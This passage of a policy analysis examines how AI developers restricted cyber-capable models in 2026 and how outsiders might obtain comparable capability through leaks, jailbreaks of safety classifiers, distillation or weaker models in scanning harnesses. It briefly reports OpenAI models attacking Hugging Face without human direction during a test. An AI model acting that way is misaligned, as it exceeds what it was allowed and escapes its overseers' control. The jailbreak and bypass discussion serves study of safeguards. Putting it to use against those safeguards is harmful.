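Anthropic's programme began with a much shorter list, the twelve launch partners named in *Project Glasswing* (2026). They are Anthropic itself, the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

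The caution was a response to a sudden jump in models' ability to write exploits. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

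Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it intended to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards first on a weaker model. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the arrangement a departure from how companies had previously released closed models.

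On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them working in power, water, health care and communications. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

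### The public version of Mythos

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing members the same day, but adds classifiers. When these detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

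The two June statements look contradictory, and a sceptic could interpret the second as a sign of competitive pressure. They are easier to reconcile if Anthropic gave up precision to release the model sooner. On 2 June it wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. Fable 5's classifiers are deliberately imprecise and cover most hacking and biology requests, including harmless ones from legitimate users.

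Whether protection also suffered is harder to tell. A public contest of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the classifiers on many kinds of request. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test before the launch. (A US government order interrupted access to both models three days after their release.)

In August, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 without letting the new users work with the model directly. Business customers could use it to scan their own code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because an attacker who can talk to the model can try to steer it. Through Claude Security, a company that built its email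 program around CalRead, the imaginary calendar code, could learn about the missing length check and receive a patch, but could not ask for the malicious invitation.

### Daybreak and the Critical rating

By the summer OpenAI had grouped its security products under the name Daybreak. These included its Cyber models, a code-scanning agent, a project to repair open-source software, and Trusted Access for Cyber, which controls who gets access to which products. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the ordinary models with adjusted safeguards, for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically to find flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Applicants to either tier undergo identity checks and monitoring, and sign legal statements about how they will use the models.

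The two Daybreak tiers differ greatly in how often they comply with security requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for one set of requests. The public GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, Daybreak Blue with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model in Daybreak Red, with 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

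On 1 September OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, was the first to reach Critical, the level above High. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research, said Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). During testing, Astra found two zero-days and combined them in one attack.

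OpenAI gave Astra's full hacking ability only to a small group of testers, including the US government and unnamed companies in the trusted access programme (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue after watching how these testers used the model. It had also held back the whole model for several weeks. In July, other OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction during a test, and OpenAI paused training for two weeks to improve its isolation and monitoring.

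On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security-tuned version of Astra, to selected Daybreak Red customers, and it intends to extend access to the rest of that tier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same harness. OpenAI began selling Critical-level hacking ability to vetted customers about two months after it had limited such ability to a handful of testers.

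### Anthropic's tiers in October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a broader Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and future models. Higher tiers have looser blocks and require stricter checks. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers monitoring, malware analysis and responding to attacks, but only organisations can get Red Team Access, which is for people who test defences by attacking them. Glasswing's members moved to the top tier, Specialized Access.

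Anthropic went from choosing partners to accepting applications. OpenAI had given access to thousands of verified individuals, but it limited its newest capability to a handful of testers. Public access changed much less. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models still blocked most security work.

In the test results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public model Claude Opus 5.5, run without its safeguards, outscored the restricted Mythos 5.1. It scored 67.6% to Mythos 5.1's 61.7% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, and 81.3% to 78.3% on a test of rediscovering known flaws. In April, outsiders had no access to an Anthropic model with Mythos-level hacking ability. By October, anyone could open an account with a model at least as capable on these tests, and only the classifiers kept them from using that ability.

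### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

How other large developers handle hacking ability is less clear. Google joined Project Glasswing as a user of Anthropic's model. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026), Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users in late October. That may have been an ordinary preview unrelated to security, and Anthropic's comparison of leading models gives no hacking score for it. Microsoft has built its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Meta and xAI have no series of restricted cyber releases comparable to those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

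Any conclusion about a race in 2026 is therefore mostly about two companies. This is a limitation because Mladenovic and colleagues' model implies that companies in the lead have the most reason to keep their AI models closed, and a race might start with a developer further back.

### Moonshot's open weights

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and published the weights eleven days later. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* described the model as close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular tests, although government testers found it well behind the best closed models at writing browser exploits. Eleven days is far too short a head start for defenders, since CalRead's maintainers needed fifty days just to write their patch. The licence restricts how others may use the weights, but a criminal group has little reason to obey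 it.

Moonshot took more care with the next version. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October through its own apps and API, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. During development, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among those the model practised on. It removed both from the training of the version intended for release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

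*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect of filtering security data out of the model's training. The model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual defences switched on. A build trained on the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the build trained without it solved 81.0%.

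Few developers publish such a comparison, and this one is useful because the two builds differed mainly in their data. It suggests that removing obvious hacking material does not remove much hacking ability, probably because the skill comes largely from learning to program. Similarly, Anthropic's Mythos Preview acquired its abilities without specific training. The filtered model failed twice as often, 19.0% of the time compared with 9.5%, but Moonshot has not published the tasks, and the percentages would fit a test with as few as 21 of them. On a test that size, the filtered model would have solved 17 tasks and the other 19, a difference that could easily be chance.

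The test also starts from a known flaw and a hint, so it doesn't measure whether the model can find zero-days or carry out an intrusion. It doesn't measure how much work restoring the missing skill would take, either. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on hacking data, which is easy to collect, so a fair test of filtering would include such training.

Moonshot justified the release by saying that it does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check the comparison because it rests on the same kind of in-house testing. If Moonshot keeps its open models behind public closed ones, restraint by the leading developers would delay its releases too, which is the opposite of what the replaceability argument assumes.

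When Moonshot could publish weights depends on what it counts as "public". Fable 5 had been available for more than four months by 24 October, but with its hacking ability blocked. If Moonshot counts the underlying model, it could publish weights with abilities that Anthropic has never given to the public. If it counts only what ordinary users can do, it would have to wait much longer.

### Does this look like a race?

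In a capability-release race, companies would respond to a competitor's release by shortening restricted periods, widening eligibility and weakening safeguards. Under matched restraint, each company would restrict more when its competitor did. Restricted periods would hold steady or lengthen, and companies would widen eligibility only as fast as their ability to check users improved.

| | Race predicts | Matched restraint predicts | What happened | Better fit |
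|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted period, general abilities | Shorter | Steady or longer | 63 days for Mythos Preview, none for Mythos 5 or 5.1, several weeks' delay for Astra | Mixed |
| Restricted period, hacking ability | Shorter | Steady or longer | Still restricted after eight months | Restraint |
| Eligibility | Wider, with looser checks | Wider only with good checks | Much wider, with stricter security rules | Unclear |
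| Safeguards for the public | Weaker | Steady or stronger | Stronger | Restraint |
| Safeguards for approved users | Weaker | Steady | Weaker | Race, or a planned second tier |

The safeguards on public models are the best evidence against a race. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading public model before April, had no classifiers that blocked hacking requests, but its successors block most such requests. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards. In one of its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of improper requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies reported these figures themselves, and a refusal rate does not measure how well a model resists a determined attacker. Still, a company that feared losing customers to a less restrictive competitor would be unlikely to increase refusals this much.

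Eligibility is harder to score. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200, then to business customers who see only the results, and finally to individual applicants. OpenAI's numbers also grew. Both companies tightened security on approved accounts as they expanded. For example, Anthropic requires approved users to accept data retention, and those in the Defense Access tier must switch to phishing-resistant logins by 15 December. But checking thousands of strangers is a weaker safeguard than choosing fifty well-known companies, however good the login system is, because each new account gives an attacker another person to bribe or impersonate.

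Both companies had also planned from the beginning to widen access. Anthropic announced in April that it would create a verification programme, and OpenAI's had already been running for two months when Mythos Preview appeared. Under a staged release, eligibility would have grown even without a competitor.

Some release dates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to competitors, but they do not prove it. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber seven days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security about ten days after news of Daybreak's new tiers, and both companies had widened access within weeks of Kimi K3's weights becoming public. However, the two companies made ten releases or announcements in about nine months, so almost anything one of them did would come shortly after something the other did. OpenAI must have started training GPT-5.4-Cyber before it saw Anthropic's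 announcement, unless it can prepare such a model in a week.

Developers' stated motives are more informative than the dates of their releases. OpenAI explained its February programme partly by the expected arrival of other companies' models, and Anthropic used the same reasoning when it enlarged Glasswing in June. Taken at face value, these statements meet half the definition of a capability-release race, because each company widened access in expectation of what others would do. The other half, an erosion of limits on access, is missing, because both companies gave more to people they had checked and less to everyone else. Competition may push a developer to give defenders access first, but the race argument also requires competition to push the developer to drop its limits on the public.

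The leading laboratories clearly converged on selective access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described, but this does not establish that they were matching each other's restraint. Two companies whose models become dangerous at about the same time may adopt similar limits independently. OpenAI attributed Astra's limits to its own framework and to the attack on Hugging Face, and did not make them conditional on anything Anthropic did.

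### Other reasons to restrict a model

Restricting access can also help a company market its models. The Machine Herald, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI released its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a few days later. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* noted that OpenAI had attracted similar attention by withholding GPT-2. Publicity may well have influenced how the companies announced their limits. It explains less well why they kept them, because the publicity comes with the announcement and the limits mostly annoy paying customers afterwards.

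Scarce computing capacity also explains some of the limits on release. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it wrote. Fable 5 cost 60% less, at $10 and $50, but Anthropic still expected more demand than it could serve. It included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge separately until it had more capacity. A company this short of capacity might have limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen customers even if the model had been harmless, so the 63 days before Fable 5 cannot all count as restraint. But a shortage would not lead a company to answer programming questions and block hacking ones, since both use the same machines.

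The commercial explanation that fits best is that developers sell approved access as a product. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue and has made them a priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which could help them secure their systems and make them regular customers. Anthropic charges its usual rates for Mythos scans. Its block on distillation protects both the public and Anthropic's lead over competitors.

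Restricting a dangerous capability costs a developer little revenue if verified customers will pay for it and everyone else will still buy the rest of the model, so restraint makes sense even when a rival releases. Most of the 2026 releases may fit this pattern, so they are weak evidence of how either company would behave if its limits began to drive away many customers.

Astra's delay is the closest case to a test of whether a developer will hold back a model when doing so could lose it business. OpenAI withheld an entire general-purpose model for several weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on the day OpenAI announced the limits, and OpenAI still gave no release date. But OpenAI had just discovered that its own models had broken into another company, and it might have been less patient if the only danger had been misuse by someone else.

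## How do people without approval get a comparable capability?

The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic kept on their models through 2026 slow attackers only if attackers can't get the same ability some other way. An attacker might gain access to the restricted model or bypass the filters on its public version. A rival developer might copy the model or match it independently. Some security companies argue that a much weaker model can provide the same ability if its harness is good enough. In the game described earlier, these routes together determine *p*, the chance that the capability circulates anyway. Most of them require money, skill or luck, so *p* varies widely between attackers.

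### Unauthorised access and theft

A handful of people in a private Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group was still using the model about two weeks later, according to Bloomberg reporting that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). The members reportedly did harmless things with it and attacked nobody (The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* draws on the same reporting). Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

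This route gives an intruder the restricted model itself, but only until the developer notices. None of these accounts suggests that the group copied the model's weights, which would have let it keep the model permanently.

David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports this. If each of 5,000 people independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. With 20,000 people, it would be 86%. Each expansion of Glasswing therefore made a leak more likely. Lindner's conclusion that China must already have the model is more of a guess. An intelligence service has better means than the Discord group that got in, and more reason to hide its access. But the group had an insider, and its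 success doesn't show that anyone else had one.

### Getting past a public model's safeguards

A jailbreak could expose the hacking ability that the classifiers on Anthropic's public models block. Anthropic believed a jailbreak prompted the US government order that interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, an episode described in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026). The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own testers judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

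Riegler and colleagues found that the usual way of counting jailbreaks exaggerates what attackers get. They had a group of small models launch 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, asking for explosives instructions, a phishing email or help with breaking into a computer. An AI judge scored 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but one of the researchers read those answers and found nothing usable. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%.

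Only one person read the answers, although three automated graders using a published scoring guide also rated GPT-4o as far more harmful. The study is more useful for learning how to measure jailbreaks than for judging the classifiers on Fable 5, because both models are old and neither one's safeguards restricted access to an ability like that of Mythos.

### Distillation

Developers without access to a restricted model can still use distillation, by training their own model on the answers of whatever version is public. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses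 Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Anthropic sent a letter connecting that campaign to China's efforts to match Mythos Preview, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

Other American companies and the US government made similar allegations. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024, and that Google documented attempts against Gemini. On 8 September the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies believe the companies have extracted billions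 of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Three weeks later OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

The evidence comes almost entirely from the accusers' own records. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the advisory lists which American model each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, which makes the advisory more specific than most. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could also produce. Anthropic's accusation therefore depends on how it linked the accounts to one another and to the three companies, which outsiders can't easily check.

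China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In April the Chinese embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed covered them. The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees that laboratories routinely distil their own models. The dispute is over whether these companies used false accounts to distil other companies' models, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address.

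#### How much hacking ability does distillation copy?

Nobody has publicly measured how much distillation contributes to hacking ability. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not show even how much it contributes to Chinese AI in general. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that abilities acquired through distillation may not hold up over time.

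Kratsios alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable 5, so K3's results are indirect evidence of how much hacking ability such copying transfers. K3 did well on general tests, but it averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. It didn't gain full control of the target on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so on 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Fable 5's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company copying its answers would collect plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit-writing.

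If that is right, safeguards on the public version also slow the copying of the restricted ability. But Moonshot found evidence against this when it filtered security material out of K3.1 Pro's training and the model kept most of its hacking ability. This suggests that a company that copied only Claude's programming ability could also gain a good deal of hacking ability. Kimi K3 may simply have been weaker on all kinds of hard problems.

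The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. The model was public for three days in June and again after the government lifted its order on 30 June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, so it had less than three weeks of access, which could have influenced the last stages of training at most. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

Only an AI developer can copy a model this way, because it takes thousands of accounts and the computing power to train a large model. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, other people can use the copied capabilities too.

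### Independent development

Another laboratory can also reach the same level independently. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the results, which Riegler and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. AISI suggested that this skill may be a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy. In that case, any company that builds a strong enough general model will probably, even without trying to, produce one that can hack.

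AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview for these results, though commentators often took them to mean that Anthropic's lead had lasted three weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a newer version that AISI received later, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Glasswing's members had been using this newer version since April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

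The expert tasks were also poorly suited to revealing a gap, because both models were close to the top of AISI's scale. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a cap on how much text it could process. The two models may still differ greatly on longer tasks.

GPT-5.5 gave a second company, OpenAI, a capability close to that of Mythos Preview, but the public did not get all of it because OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. The replaceability argument requires another developer to match the capability and then release it with fewer limits. Open-weight developers are the obvious candidates, though they were still some months behind.

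### Weaker models in a good harness

Some critics of Project Glasswing think cheap models could already do most of what Anthropic had shown, so attackers don't need to wait for a rival to catch up. Using these models would be the easiest route, since anyone can download them. The argument began within days of the Mythos Preview announcement and has mostly been about two of the flaws Anthropic published, in the free operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD.

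The FreeBSD flaw is a missing length check, much like the one in CalRead, the imaginary calendar code. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is much subtler, because it appears only when very large numbers wrap round and make two contradictory comparisons both true.

#### Small models on isolated code

Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave the code containing each flaw to eight models, most of them small and most open-weight. Each model got a single question and no tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 got part of it, and another model labeled the code robust. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws.

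A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test with most of the other models. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs, but Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b wrongly reported a flaw every time.

False alarms matter because almost all code is sound. Suppose CalRead has 1,000 functions and one is flawed. A model that always catches the flaw but also flags 20% of the sound functions would give the two maintainers about 200 false reports. If it flagged only 1% of them, they would get about ten. An attacker has to check the same reports but can stop at the first usable flaw, while the maintainers need to find them all.

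#### Scanning without hints

Fort had given the models the right function and, for OpenBSD, a hint about the kind of arithmetic involved. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, left out this help. AISLE built a simple scanner in which a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found it in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they correctly did not report it in 17 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b was right about the repaired code every time in the scanner, after being wrong every time when working alone.

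AISLE then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of possible bugs passed the automatic review. The team examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The experiments cost under $100 in total fees, not counting the work of the experts who built the scanner and checked its output. The follow-up doesn't report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw again.

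In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent tester clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first. A second run found it, but the scanner had buried it under false positives. This is compatible with Fort's good result on the repaired file, which counted only reports of that one flaw.

Anthropic's model did much better on false alarms. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of the flaws that Mythos Preview reported in open-source projects, and 90.8% were real (Help Net Security, *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*). Over 21,000 others had no outside review, and the 1,900 may not have been typical of them. AISLE did not publish a comparable rate for its hundreds of candidates.

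#### Public models at full strength

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which anyone could pay to use at the time. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, ran them in a free coding harness called opencode. The model first divided the file containing the flaw into sections. Separate copies of the model then examined one section each and could look at the rest of the project if needed.

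Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg, which plays video, or in wolfSSL, which encrypts connections. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model found a missing check in the right place but was wrong about what an attacker could do with it.

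Vidoc chose the files, so its models didn't have to find the right one among thousands. It put the cost at under $30 a file. At $30 each, examining all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel would cost about $1 million, so a real search would need some way to pick promising files first. Vidoc also didn't report how many false alarms the models raised.

#### Semgrep's test

Semgrep, another seller of code-scanning tools, objected that recognising a flaw is much easier once someone has pointed to it. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the two flawed files and asked them simply to find the vulnerability. No model gave a fully correct answer in eight attempts per file. Semgrep then repeated the test with only the flawed function.

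| Test | Models | What they saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | 8, mostly small | The flawed function, with context or hints | Found by all 8 | Found fully by 1, partly by 1 |
| Fort, scanner | 6, mostly small | The whole file, with a briefing written by a model | Found in 13 of 18 runs | No result published |
| Vidoc Security | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | The file in sections | Found in 6 of 6 runs | Opus 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 0 of 3 |
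| Semgrep, whole file | 5, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | The file and a plain request | No full answer in 40 runs | No full answer in 40 runs |
| Semgrep, function only | The same 5 | The flawed function and a plain request | Nature of the flaw recognised by all 3 closed models | Full answer in at most 4 of 40 runs |

Vidoc and Semgrep tested the same two leading models on the same files and got nearly opposite results. Part of the difference is in the scoring. On the OpenBSD function, Semgrep required three separate components of the flaw, and Opus 4.6 identified two of them in seven of its eight runs, which Vidoc might have counted as a success. The rest of the difference probably comes from the harness, since Vidoc's planning step automatically split the file into small pieces, and Semgrep's models also did much better when shown a small piece.

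The objection about narrowed code is only partly right. Giving a model the flawed function makes the task far easier, but software can do much of the work of narrowing down the code without knowing where the flaw is. The objection about hints is harder to answer, because the OpenBSD result for small models depends on a hint that no real searcher would have.

#### When the harness does nearly all the work

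Riegler and colleagues tested an extreme case of this argument with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, smaller than the full GPT-2. They wrote a 550-line program with nine deliberate flaws and built a harness that combined the model with conventional security tools. Some tools searched the code for suspicious patterns, and others fed the program prepared inputs to see whether it crashed. The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. When the researchers removed the parts they had built by hand, the model could not trigger any of the flaws. It pointed to two suspicious lines and named the type of flaw correctly for one.

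The paper argues from this that capability belongs to the whole system, so restricting only the model leaves part of the danger unaddressed. The experiment shows that a system's score can be almost useless for judging the model inside it. But it's weak evidence that small models can replace Mythos, because the model contributed nothing that another component hadn't already found. The researchers had also improved the harness five times against the same nine flaws. They acknowledge this and call the experiment a case study. They never tried a larger model, so they can't tell how much a better one would have added.

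AgentFlow, which Riegler and colleagues cite, is stronger evidence. Its developers let software redesign the harness around an open-weight model, then used the resulting system to search a widely used web browser for flaws. It found ten previously unknown flaws, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. A company or a well-funded criminal group could pay for that, but few individuals could.

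Riegler and colleagues consider the objection that building a good harness takes expertise, so restricting the best models still stops the typical attacker. They agree that the barrier is real for that attacker, but argue that policy is aimed at states and organised crime, which already have experts, and that once someone publishes a harness, others can use it without building their own. The second argument is better, and AISLE's scanner, which anyone can now download, is an example. The first leaves out the less capable attackers in Commey's model, who depend mostly on public release.

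#### A later comparison on web flaws

By August, business customers could scan code with Mythos through Claude Security. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) compared it with other models on a common kind of web flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Mythos found 20 of the 144 examples that reviewers had confirmed in four projects, or 13.9%, which placed it 15th of 17. Kimi K3 found 24.4% and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%.

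The comparison is not quite fair to Mythos, because Claude Security looks for many kinds of flaw at once and Semgrep used a different method to score its answers. Semgrep found that GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, which is more than the difference between most models. Even so, a defender with this problem had several good substitutes for Mythos, some of them open-weight.

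### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

These tests measured whether a model could find a flaw. None involved writing and running an exploit. Fort did ask the small models how they would attack FreeBSD. Their plans were plausible, but none included the step that made Mythos Preview's exploit work, and AISLE didn't test the alternatives they proposed. Fort accepts that writing exploits may depend more on the strongest models, and Vidoc gives the same caveat about its own results.

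Exploitation is also where Mythos Preview seems to have improved most. Anthropic ran several generations of its models on ExploitBench and found that all of them could trigger the known flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 made any progress towards controlling what happened next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar view from public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one index and drew a trend line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

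The central estimate is that ordinary progress would have produced a model like Mythos Preview around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. That puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over a competing model, GPT-5.5, was closer to three or four months, and the two intervals overlap.

Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, for which it knew of no good benchmark. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their average for 2025, but Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE's record also suggests that finding new flaws never depended on Mythos. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*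 counts three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in one release cycle. The tally comes from an interested party, but the flaws are on public record.

A model that can write exploits can use them to check its own findings, because a working attack shows that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised so few false alarms. A weaker model is therefore at a disadvantage both in writing exploits and in sorting real flaws from false alarms.

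Weaker models are therefore better substitutes for restricted ones when used by defenders than when used by most attackers. CalRead's maintainers need only a report that the length check is missing. A criminal who can't write exploits gets much less from that report, but it may be all an expert team needs, since the team can write the exploit itself.

### Do refused users switch?

The circumvention argument also depends on people using these routes when a provider turns them away, and there is little evidence that they do. Neither the tests above nor the distillation disclosures tracked what users did after a refusal. Hugging Face used open-weight models while defending itself against OpenAI's runaway models in July, but that is one company's response to an emergency.

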